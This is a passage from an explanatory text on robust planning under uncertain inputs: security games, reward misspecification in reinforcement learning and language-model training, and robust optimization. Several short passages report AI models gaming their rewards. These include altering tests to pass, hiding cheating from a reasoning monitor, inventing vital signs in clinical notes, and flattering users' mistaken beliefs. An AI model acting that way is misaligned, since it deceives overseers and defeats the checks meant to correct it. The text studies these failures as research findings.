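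The logit model's advantage over the standard solution depended on how much the defender's payoffs varied across the tied nodes. In the 16-node game with the newer scores, five nodes tied, and the defender's payoffs at them differed by only 1.3. The standard solution's predicted payoff was −76.92, but it yielded about −77.4. The logit model improved on this by between 0.03 and 0.49, or at most 0.6 percent. With the older scores, nine nodes tied, and the defender's payoffs at them ranged from −63.1 to −91.7. The standard solution's predicted payoff was −63.1, but it yielded about −80. The paper's headline gains of 46 to 175 percent come from a separate test of 25 parameter settings with rescaled payoffs, and they are hard to reconcile with these figures.

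Real attackers may not follow a logit rule, so Rahman and colleagues also tested one commitment, computed for λ = 2, against 18 attackers of various kinds. It did better than the standard solution against 12 of them, by as much as 1.08 when the attacker broke near-ties in the most harmful way. It did about as well against two and worse against four, by 0.12 to 0.24. Those four attackers mostly or always chose a single target that they calculated to be best, and they broke the tie as the standard solution assumes.

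The evidence is narrow because the games are played only once, so the attacker never learns, and both networks come from the same eight vulnerabilities. The rule also treats mistakes about different targets as independent, which is doubtful for identical copies of one server. The comparison omits the simplest alternative, a standard solution with a margin added, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

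The values of λ are the weakest part of the test. Rahman and colleagues base their realistic range, 0.5 to 2, on experiments on physical security. But the effect of λ depends on the payoff scale, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. The attacker's payoffs in these networks can exceed 100, and at λ = 0.5 a target worth 10 more than another is 148 times as likely to be attacked. Most of the 144 cases therefore involve attackers who rarely make a costly mistake, and they provide little evidence about erratic ones.

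### Several defenders

Suppose the city police protect a station, a port authority protects a harbour, and an attacker finds the two equally attractive. The tie can't be broken in both defenders' favour, because each would rather the other were attacked. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that earlier work assumed each defender expects the attack that is worst for itself. But one attacker can't carry out both attacks, and the assumption makes sense only at an exact tie. If the harbour becomes slightly more attractive, it is certain to be attacked and the station is safe. Either defender may then want to move its guards, so the old strategies may no longer be an equilibrium. The worst case for one defender may be good for the other, so preparing for the worst payoffs doesn't solve the problem.

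Their robust version gives the attacker probabilities that change smoothly with the payoffs. These can follow the logit rule or any other rule with a few general properties, mainly that the attacker chooses any target more than δ worse than the best with probability below ε. If no defender can gain more than ζ by moving its guards in the specified game, and every payoff and attack probability is wrong by at most η, then no defender can gain more than ζ + bη in the true game. The constant b depends on the game and on how abruptly the attacker's choices change.

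Mutzari and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that finds such strategies in games where the defenders have too few guards to make a target almost completely safe. The strategies protect all targets almost equally but leave one slightly less protected, so the attack very probably comes there. Each defender starts by covering the targets where an attack would hurt it most, so it has little to gain from redirecting the attack.

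The guarantee can be weak because b can be large. In the paper's worked example, a single defender with payoffs from 0 to 3 guards one target 49 percent of the time and the other 51 percent. For errors of 0.01, the paper calculates that the defender could gain at most 0.665 by changing this split. But under the paper's suggested logit rule, with λ = 250, errors of that size can bring back an exact tie, and recalculating gives a possible gain of about 0.97. Smooth behaviour removes the jump in theory, but a very precise attacker still produces a change that is nearly as abrupt.

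### What each remedy assumes and costs

Intervals for the attacker's payoffs can supply the margin, which somebody would otherwise have to choose. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) calculates the lowest and highest average gain that each target could offer. The attacker can count on the largest of the lowest gains, so they might attack any target whose highest gain is at least that large. The defender then chooses the commitment with the best guaranteed result over those targets. If an unguarded A or B could be worth anything from 4 to 6, the defender has to guard A slightly more than 60 percent of the time, with an expected loss of 1.20. The algorithm is fast even with many targets, but it assumes interchangeable guards who can go anywhere and an attacker who makes no mistakes.

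Intervals that are too narrow can be worse than none. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) computed strategies for a leader whose two patrols hunt an intruder trying to reach one of three exits. A capture is worth 1 to the leader. They then changed the intruder's rewards at the exits, originally 5, 10 and 3, and recorded the leader's worst result.

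| Width of the intervals used | Value the solver computed | Worst result, errors up to 1 | Worst result, errors up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The unprotected patrols lost almost half their computed value. Intervals 2 wide, which allow for errors of up to 1, fully protected against errors of that size but did worse than the unprotected patrols when errors were larger. Intervals 4 wide performed well at every error size tested, but gave up about a fifth of the value originally computed. They also took longer to compute, but still about a minute or less for this game.

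A model of imperfect response requires the most assumptions, since it needs a rule for the attacker's mistakes and a value of λ. The MATCH method needs neither. According to *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), it limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from the best choice. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which MATCH could outperform quantal models with badly set parameters.

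The guard at A and B makes the prices comparable. The strategy in the last row minimizes the highest possible cost without assuming anything about the attacker.

| Remedy | Time guarding A | Cost if the payoffs are right | Cost if A is worth 5.5 to the attacker | Cost if the attacker follows a logit rule with λ = 2 | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00, if the tie breaks well | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
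| Margin of 0.1 | 51% | 1.02 | 4.90 | 2.77 | 4.90 |
| Payoffs from 4 to 6 | just over 60% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Logit model, λ = 2 | 66% | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| No assumption | 83% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The thin margin adds almost nothing to the defender's loss, but it gives almost no protection against an imprecise attacker. The logit commitment also protects against payoff errors, although it doesn't model them, because it too moves the defender's strategy away from the tie. If λ is uncertain, a low guess is safer here. A defender who plans for λ = 10 guards A about 55 percent of the time and loses 2.01 if λ is actually 2, which is 0.61 more than necessary. A defender who plans for λ = 2 when it is actually 10 loses only 0.20 more than necessary.

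An analyst who has only a solver's commitment can start by listing every follower response whose payoff is within the plausible error of the best one, along with the leader's result for each. If the worst of those results is acceptable, the commitment needs no change. Otherwise, the analyst can move the commitment away from the harmful responses in small steps, recomputing the leader's loss at each step for both correct and incorrect payoffs. For the guard, going from 50 to just over 60 percent increases the loss by 0.20 if the supplied payoffs are exact and the tie breaks in the guard's favor, but reduces it by 3.80 if A is worth even slightly more to the attacker than B.

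## Testing a reward function before a policy is optimized for it

A patrol schedule is chosen once, but a robot that collects cans makes a new decision at every step, and each decision affects later ones. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has *states* (the situations the robot can be in), *actions* it can take in each state, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a *reward* for each action in each state. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy's value is the average total of its discounted rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

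### How reward errors add up

Suppose every supplied reward is within ε of the true one. The value of any fixed policy is then wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). By the same argument as for plans, the loss is at most twice this error, so the policy that is optimal for the supplied rewards loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2. A robot can lose the full 2 if it has to choose once between two permanent jobs whose true rewards differ by 0.02 per step, and the errors make them look equal.

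As with plans, an error that is the same for every option does no harm in a single decision, such as the one-step choices in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). But it can matter in a sequence of decisions. For example, if a designer accidentally gave the robot a bonus for every action it took on a low battery, the best policy might be to leave the battery low.

The can-collecting robot, which earns 1 per can and loses 3 per rescue, shows how the errors add up. Assume that with a charged battery it collects one can per step, and each step has a 50 percent chance of leaving the battery low. On a low battery, it can spend one step recharging or keep collecting. If it keeps collecting, each step has a 10 percent chance of draining the battery, in which case the robot collects nothing, has to be rescued and starts the next step recharged. The table gives the value of each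 policy from a full charge, with γ at 0.99.

| Penalty for a rescue | Keep collecting on a low battery | Recharge on a low battery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.4 | 66.9 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| 3.1 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 66.9 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 66.9 |

The best policy changes at a penalty of 3.04, from collecting, which leads to a rescue about once every 12 steps, to recharging, which never does. If the true penalty is 3.1 and the designer enters 3, the average reward for collecting on a low battery is wrong by only 0.01, because the penalty applies one time in ten. The loss is 0.49, well within the limit of 2, even though the robot keeps collecting when it should recharge.

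### Jumps at ties

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that such jumps occur wherever a finite number of actions tie for best in some state, because an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make any one of them the only best action. Xu adds a tiny bonus to the long-run value of one tied action, calculates the rewards that would produce exactly those values, and shows that they differ from the original rewards by at most 1 + γ times the bonus. To remain optimal, a policy that had picked a different action must switch to the one with the bonus, and a policy that had chosen equally among ten tied actions must move 90 percent of its probability to that action.

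Xu also gives the standard result that the optimal values change by at most ε/(1 − γ). So if the rewards are nearly right everywhere, a policy that jumps at a tie can't lose much value. If a policy jumps to behaviour that people find terrible, the rewards for that behaviour must have been badly wrong. For example, if the people who fetch the robot think a rescue every 12 steps is absurd, the penalty of 3 was too low.

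Language models fit this framework if the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment. Ties seem likely, since there are many good ways to phrase an answer, and a reward that checks only the final answer gives every correct solution the same score. The theorems show that at an exact tie, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal policy. They don't show how often an accidental error would do so, or that training finds the optimal policy.

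In Xu's experiments, two 72-billion-parameter models went through the same training, except for a slight change to one of three reward models, and scored quite differently on tests of safety and human values. Some of the difference could be chance, because only one model was trained for each version of the reward, and Xu acknowledges that results commonly vary from run to run.

Other cases that Xu discusses involve large errors. When researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, the rate at which the model tried to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80 percent. Giving full reward for tampering is a large error, so this case provides little evidence about small ones.

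In other settings, jumps may be uncommon. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024), which covers simulated control tasks and a video game, describes the optimal policy as usually changing smoothly with the reward but occasionally jumping. The two accounts are compatible because a robot arm can move slightly further, while a language model has to choose one word or another.

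Designers can smooth out the jumps with *entropy regularization*, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The best policy then follows the same logit rule as the imprecise attackers, but uses each action's long-run value, including later bonuses, instead of the attacker's gain. In this rule, λ equals 1/α, where α is the size of the bonus. Xu proves that a reward error of ε can shift at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability between actions in any state.

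For the robot, an α of 0.1 is enough. On a low battery it keeps collecting 67 percent of the time if the penalty is 3 and 63 percent if it is 3.1. The formula's limit on this shift is 5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1. To guarantee a shift of no more than 5 percentage points, α would have to be 10. If the true penalty is 3.1 and the designer enters it correctly, the randomized policy loses 0.20 and the ordinary policy loses nothing. If the designer enters 3 instead, the randomized policy loses 0.22 and the ordinary policy loses 0.49.

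### Why a small average error isn't enough

The limit of 2ε/(1 − γ) requires the error to be small for every action in every state, but designers usually check a reward on a sample of existing behaviour. Suppose the sample comes from a robot that always recharges. The sample contains no rescues, so its average error is zero even if the true penalty for a rescue is 10 and the designer entered 3. The optimized robot will then keep collecting when its battery is low, and its policy's true value will be 9.9 instead of 66.9.

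Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse this problem for language models that learn from an automated judge. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, a model produces good outputs, worth 0, 99 percent of the time and bad outputs, worth −1, the other 1 percent. The judge correctly scores good outputs at 0 but scores bad ones at 1, so its average error is only 0.02. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The share of bad outputs rises from 1 percent to 7 percent when β is 2, 60 percent when it is 5, and 99.6 percent when it is 10.

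A guarantee based on average error must therefore account for how far the policy moves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that the gap between a policy's estimated and true value is at most the average error times a coverage coefficient. In this example, the coefficient is the largest factor by which training has raised any output's probability. When β is 10, the coefficient is 99.6, so the gap can be at most 99.6 × 0.02, or 1.99. The actual gap is also 1.99, because the judge's average score is 0.996 and the true average is −0.996.

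Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest working out which outputs the model would produce if it were optimized for the current judge. They would then sample from those outputs, giving extra weight to the rarer ones, label the sample with true scores, and use these to correct the judge before the real training starts.

In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge rewarded completeness. This encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the model.

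| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling notes the judge would favour | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A stronger language model supplied the quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show what physicians would think of the notes. A second experiment used trivia questions with known answers and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user's mistaken belief. The original model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time, and optimizing for the judge raised that to 37.7 percent. The optimized model was still wrong more than 33 percent of the time after 256 labels on ordinary answers, compared with 2.1 percent after 256 labels chosen by the new method. The method's theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which designers usually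 can't verify.

Another approach is to limit how far the policy moves from the original. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect reward often improved true performance up to a point and then reduced it. The paper proposes a rule for stopping early. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a guaranteed minimum for the improvement in true reward when the supplied and true rewards are correlated under the original policy. Staying within that guarantee prevents harm but sometimes rules out a policy that would have been better by both rewards.

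### Rewards that leave something out

Sometimes a reward is wrong because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved an early and influential result on how much harm this can do. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the reward includes only some of them. One example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two.

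A smaller example meets all the theorem's conditions. Let a be revenue and b be well-being. The true worth of an outcome is a + b, and limited resources require that eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2. The system starts with low revenue and is rewarded only for raising it.

| Revenue, a | Well-being, b | True worth, a + b |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.49 | −1.00 | −0.51 |
| 0.69 | −5.00 | −4.31 |
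| 0.69 | −10.00 | −9.31 |

At first, optimizing the reward raises true worth. After that, each small gain in revenue requires a larger loss of well-being. Revenue can never exceed 0.693, but the optimizer will accept any loss of well-being to get slightly closer to that limit.

According to the theorem, fully optimizing an incomplete reward eventually pushes true worth below any given level, however low. This requires two main conditions. First, the feasible states with at least a given true worth must form a bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough is either impossible or does more harm than good. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If well-being in the example couldn't go below −1, true worth would never fall below −0.51. The model also assumes that all the attributes compete for resources, so it doesn't cover an omitted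 attribute that improves along with the rewarded ones. Finally, it assumes that the optimizer keeps going, whereas a real project might stop at the second row.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes at their current levels, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The second is to keep updating the reward so that it includes the attributes that currently give the most true worth per unit of resource. In the first row of the table, revenue gives 2.7 and well-being 0.6, so rewarding revenue makes sense. In the second row, both give 1, and the designers should stop. The second remedy works only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

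Later work shows that listing every attribute isn't enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant system that has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off between them, the system may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the model used in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless the reward is specified in astronomical detail, but even a crude reward can improve on the present situation if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough. A reward that was good enough for one system may therefore need retesting before a more capable system uses it.

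### Errors that do no harm, or even help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward error can also speed up training. The paper studies policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that score above the current average and lower the probability of the rest. In the simplest version of its model, the push on an output at each moment is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

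Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 1 percent of the time, a mediocre answer (reward 0.5) 50 percent of the time, and a worthless answer (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.26. Training pushes the model toward an answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the excellent answer and 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the mediocre one. Training therefore favours the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can get stuck there for an arbitrarily long time. If the designer wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the average falls to 0.01, the push toward the excellent answer rises to 0.0099, and the mediocre answer starts to become less likely.

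| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets a very high score | Harmful: the policy may settle on it |
| A bad output gets a middling score | Harmful: it can slow progress |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Benign, unless the output is really the best one |
| An output that the initial policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
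| A common, mediocre output gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy moves past it |

The fourth row seems to contradict Dandapanthula and colleagues, who consider rare, overrated outputs the main danger, but the two results treat the length of training differently. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the initial probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, while Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training continues until it reaches its optimum. An error that is harmless in a short run could therefore be disastrous in a long one.

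The theorems cover simplified policies with a single prompt and exact updates. Shang and colleagues also used their categories to improve the usual test of a reward model, which counts how often it ranks a better output above a worse one. Versions of this test that accounted for harm typically predicted the trained model's performance better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. A reward model's score on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore a poor substitute for training a policy and evaluating it.

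A rising reward during training is also weak evidence. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the average reward rises steadily while the best response becomes less likely relative to a second-best one that started out twice as likely.

### Running the tests

An analyst can test a reward function before anyone relies on the resulting policy.

1. Solve or train again with each uncertain reward at both ends of its interval, and with several rewards changed together.
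2. Compare the resulting policies by their true outcomes, such as cans collected and rescues needed, instead of by their total reward.
3. List the near-ties. A reward error of ε can change the gap between two actions' long-run values by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), so only actions within that distance of the best one can overtake it.
4. Optimize a trial policy for the reward, collect the behaviour it favours, and ask people to judge that behaviour without showing them the formula.

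For a trained policy, the first step needs a baseline of several policies trained on the unchanged reward, since these may differ by chance as much as policies trained on different rewards. At least some runs should start from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied rewards learned from human feedback. They point out that much earlier work tested such rewards only on the policies trained alongside them, and they looked for failures that appear when a new policy learns from the finished reward.

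The true outcome in the second step can be as simple as a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an example from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. This score may give feedback too rarely to learn from, so designers train on a reward that gives it more often. They can still use the simple score to compare the finished policies.

Near-ties can be easy to miss. With a penalty of 3, recharging once instead of collecting lowers the robot's long-run value by only 0.01, far less than the limit of 2 for errors of 0.01. The analyst should look at what the robot would do under each alternative and ask whether the people responsible consider a rescue every 12 steps about as good as no rescues. If they don't, they can correct the penalty without thinking of a number first.

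People's judgements of behaviour also need checking. Xu cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback raised a model's performance by 9.4 points as judged by human evaluators, while its true performance fell by 1.8. The model had become more persuasive, so evaluators need a way to check the facts, such as the answer key for a problem or the recording a clinical note was based on.

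After fixing a reward, the analyst should repeat the tests with a check that was not used in training. When researchers penalized a coding model for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the model passed more tests honestly. But it still cheated in some cases, and the monitor almost never caught it because the model no longer mentioned cheating in its written reasoning.

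## Computing a plan that tolerates input errors

When a test shows that a plan depends on doubtful numbers, the analyst can try to measure them better. If that isn't possible, the analyst can use *robust optimization* to look for a different plan that still works when the numbers are wrong by up to a stated amount.

The analyst first chooses an *uncertainty set*, the set of input values for which the plan must work. In the *robust counterpart* of the problem, a plan must satisfy the constraints for every input in that set, not just for the supplied numbers. The *robust solution* is the plan with the best worst-case value over the set. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski state three assumptions behind this definition: the planner fixes the whole plan before learning the true numbers, takes responsibility for the outcome only if those numbers lie in the uncertainty set, and can't tolerate any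 constraint violation when they do.

### Protecting against interval errors

A constraint that has to hold for infinitely many inputs may look impossible to check, but with intervals only the worst case matters. Suppose the constraint is a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, and each true coefficient is within dⱼ of the supplied one, āⱼ. The left side is largest when every coefficient is wrong by the full amount in the harmful direction, so the robust constraint is

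ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ| ≤ b.

If the limit b could be too high by e, the constraint uses b − e instead. The solver can remove the absolute values by replacing each |xⱼ| with an extra variable yⱼ and requiring −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that the robust counterpart is then a slightly larger linear program.

The depot that ships 999 tonnes and has to keep at least 1 had the constraint x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. To tolerate errors of up to 0.1 percent in both coefficients, the plan has to satisfy 0.999x₁ − 1.001 × 999 ≥ 1, so the depot has to receive about 1,002 tonnes instead of 1,000. Receiving this extra 0.2 percent prevents a possible shortfall of about 200 percent of the required minimum.

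Shadow prices give a good estimate of how much such protection reduces a plan's value. If the agency's budget costs could all be 2 percent too low, its robust plan is about (47.1, 52.9), with a value of 100.47 instead of 100.50. The loss is small because an extra budget unit adds only 0.01 to the value. If every hour of work could also take 2 percent more staff time, the robust plan becomes (49.0, 49.0) and its value drops to 98.5, because an extra staff-hour adds 0.99.

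Equations need different treatment. If the cost of 2 in 2x + y = 150 could be anything from 1.96 to 2.04, a fixed plan can satisfy the equation at every possible cost only if x is zero. The analyst should therefore first ask whether the rule is really an upper or a lower limit.

### Limiting how many errors occur at once

The operations researcher A. L. Soyster studied robust linear programs in 1973. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call his version extremely conservative because it sets every coefficient to its worst value at the same time. For a van carrying 100 parcels, each up to 1 kilogram heavier or lighter than its label, full protection means leaving 100 kilograms of capacity unused. Independent errors would almost never add up to that much.

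For random errors, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use an ellipsoid, a rounded uncertainty set that leaves out the corners where many coefficients are at their worst together. The constraint becomes

expected left side + Ω × its standard deviation ≤ limit.

With normally distributed errors, the chance of a violation is at most e^(−Ω²/2), so with an Ω of 5.24 it is at most about one in a million. The standard deviation contains a square root, so the problem is no longer linear, but solvers can still handle large cases.

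Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, keep the problem linear by limiting the number of coefficients that can go wrong at once. They call this limit Γ, and their constraint is

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + (the largest total of dⱼ|xⱼ| over any Γ of the terms) ≤ b.

A Γ of 0 gives the nominal constraint, and a Γ of n gives Soyster's. To find the largest total overrun without trying every combination, the solver minimizes Γz + p₁ + … + pₙ, where z and the pⱼ can't be negative and z + pⱼ is at least dⱼ|xⱼ|. For possible overruns of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and a Γ of 2, setting z to 3, p₁ to 2 and the other pⱼ to 0 gives 8, the sum of the two largest overruns, and no other choice gives less. The added terms and constraints can all be written in linear form, so the method also works for whole-number problems.

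If no more than Γ coefficients are wrong, the plan is guaranteed to be feasible. If all n coefficients are wrong, but their errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of a violation is at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)). For the van, a Γ of about 30 keeps this chance below 1 percent and leaves 30 kilograms unused instead of 100.

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. They used 200 items weighing 20 to 29 units each and a limit of 4,000 units. The weights could be wrong by up to 10 percent.

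| Γ | Chance of exceeding the limit, at most | Value of the selection | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guarantee | 5,592 | 0 |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

These probabilities come from a sharper bound than the formula above, which gives 3.4 percent for a Γ of 36.8. With either bound, most of the loss in objective value under full protection comes from guarding against combinations of errors that hardly ever occur when the errors are independent.

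Errors with a common cause can still overload the knapsack. At a Γ of 36.8, the selection leaves at most 107 units spare, a little under 3 percent of the limit, so a scale that reads 5 percent low for every item would certainly cause an overload. Human estimates often share a bias in the same way, since someone who is optimistic about one project's cost tends to be optimistic about the next. The analyst can treat the shared bias as a separate uncertain number, protect against its full interval, and use Γ only for the remaining errors.

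### What protection costs

Protecting the NETLIB plans against errors of 0.1 percent worsened the objective by less than 1 percent in every problem. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that modeling the errors with intervals or with ellipsoids gave fairly similar results on these problems.

The two robust designs differed more for the antenna with 40 rings, whose nominal design had a predicted unwanted response of 0.018 but produced far more. With the same errors of 0.1 percent, the ellipsoidal design had a predicted response of 0.065 and stayed below 0.066 in 100 simulations, while the interval design had a predicted response of 0.110 and stayed at about that level. Both robust designs had worse predicted responses than the nominal design but performed much better in use, and the ellipsoidal design sacrificed less predicted performance.

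Another of their examples is a framework of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one main load. A stray load one hundredth as strong could make that design perform 17 times worse on their measure of stiffness. A design that allowed for stray loads up to a tenth as strong as the main load was only 0.24 percent worse under the main load.

These losses are small partly because the assumed errors are small. People's estimates can easily be off by 20 percent. If every hour in the agency's programs could use 20 percent more staff time and money than stated, the robust plan would be worth 83.75, a sixth less than the nominal plan. With a loss that large, it may be better to improve the estimates.

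### Choosing the uncertainty set

An interval for each input doesn't specify which errors can occur together. In *RobustOPT* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system in which language models help people build robust formulations, the user chooses this explicitly. In one example, an investor splits money equally between two assets whose estimated returns could be wrong by up to 3 and 4 percentage points, respectively. If both errors can reach their limits together, the worst loss is 3.50 points. If the investor instead restricts the errors to an ellipse that excludes this case, the worst loss is 2.69 points.

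The choice between joint and separate limits on the inputs can also change the plan. In another of their examples, a service provider divides 20 blocks of work among five sites whose costs depend on common factors. With a joint limit on the factors, the best plan has a worst-case cost of 8,389 yuan. If each factor can reach its own limit independently, the same plan could cost up to 10,336 yuan, and moving 7.77 of the 20 blocks lowers the worst-case cost to 9,761 yuan. Both calculations are correct, so someone who knows the sites has to decide which description fits them.

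A planner who uses separate intervals can also miss a chance to cancel out risk. Jin and colleagues describe two suppliers whose surcharges always add up to 1. A buyer who splits a one-unit order equally pays a surcharge of exactly 0.5. With separate intervals from 0 to 1, every split appears to have a worst case of 1, so the buyer sees no reason to split the order.

A plan is robust only relative to its uncertainty set. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an inventory example in which a solution protected against one set of errors is less robust than the nominal solution when measured against another set. Intervals that were too narrow had a similar effect on the patrols hunting an intruder.

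An analyst can start with the widened interval for each input, link the errors that share a cause, and solve for several sizes of the set of allowed errors, recording how much value the plan gives up each time. It's then worth testing the chosen plan on errors somewhat larger than the set allows. If the plan's performance drops sharply just outside the set, a larger set may be worth the additional loss in value.

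### Worst case, regret or probability

Robust optimization ranks plans by their worst value, but other rules can rank them differently. Suppose a town scores bus plans on morning and evening service. The Even plan scores 50 on both, the Mixed plan scores 40 for morning and 80 for evening, and the Evening plan scores 0 for morning and 120 for evening. Based on residents' answers, the weight on evening service could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, and the best guess is 70 percent.

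| Plan | Total at 10% | Total at 70% | Total at 90% | Worst total | Largest loss | Total reached with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 58 | 50 |
| Mixed | 44 | 68 | 76 | 44 | **32** | 68 |
| Evening | 12 | 84 | 108 | 12 | 38 | **84** |

The worst-case rule picks Even. *Minimax regret* picks Mixed, the plan whose largest possible loss, compared with the best plan for the same weight, is smallest. By this rule, the tenant should take the Market flat. A probability constraint requires the plan to reach a result with a stated probability. If the weight has a 5 percent chance of being 10 percent and is otherwise 70 or 90 percent, this rule picks Evening.

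The worst-case rule suits a minimum that must be met, such as a service level that the town has promised by law. It is less convincing when the uncertain number is a weight, because a low total then needn't mean that anything has gone wrong. If every plan performed poorly in the morning, a high weight on mornings would lower every total, and the town couldn't avoid this by choosing another plan. Minimax regret compares plans under the same weight, so a drop that is equal for every plan doesn't affect it. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls minimax regret especially suitable when a person's answers only put limits on what their preferences might be.

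Regret is also useful for choosing what to ask next. *UCP-Networks* (2013) proposes asking the question whose answer would most reduce the largest possible loss. If residents confirmed that the evening weight was at least 30 percent, the Evening plan's largest loss would fall from 38 to 16, and Evening would replace Mixed.

One objection is that regret depends on the list of options, as *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) notes. Adding a Morning plan that scores 120 and 0 raises Mixed's largest loss to 64 and leaves Even's at 58, so the town switches from Mixed to Even because of a plan it doesn't choose. For the same reason, a small largest loss on the current list doesn't show that the weights were measured well. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to estimate the weights, because its policies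 change and a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, object that minimax regret can give less protection than ignoring the uncertainty. Suppose one plan is worth 40, 50 or 60 in the bad, expected and good cases, and another is worth 30, 49 or 100. The nominal choice, which considers only the expected case, is the first plan. Minimax regret picks the second, because the first could fall 40 short of the best choice and the second at most 10, even though the second is worth less in the bad case. They add that the rule is hard to compute even for many linear programs, though not for a short list like the town's.

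Probability constraints are the least cautious of the three, but they need a probability distribution for the uncertain input. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski doubt that one exists for a fixed but unknown number. An analyst may know how far measurements scatter around a true value without knowing the distribution of the true value given one measurement. They also question how useful a 99 percent guarantee is to someone who decides only once, such as when choosing a pension fund, and can't average the result over many tries.

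In Bayesian terms, a probability can express a degree of belief, as in the correction for the optimizer's curse, but that belief is then another human input that needs testing. If the chance of a 10 percent weight is 15 percent rather than 5 percent, the probability rule switches from the Evening plan to the Even plan. For a weight that somebody has judged rather than measured, minimax regret is usually the better starting point, with the worst total shown beside it in case one outcome would be intolerable.

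### Is robust optimization too cautious?

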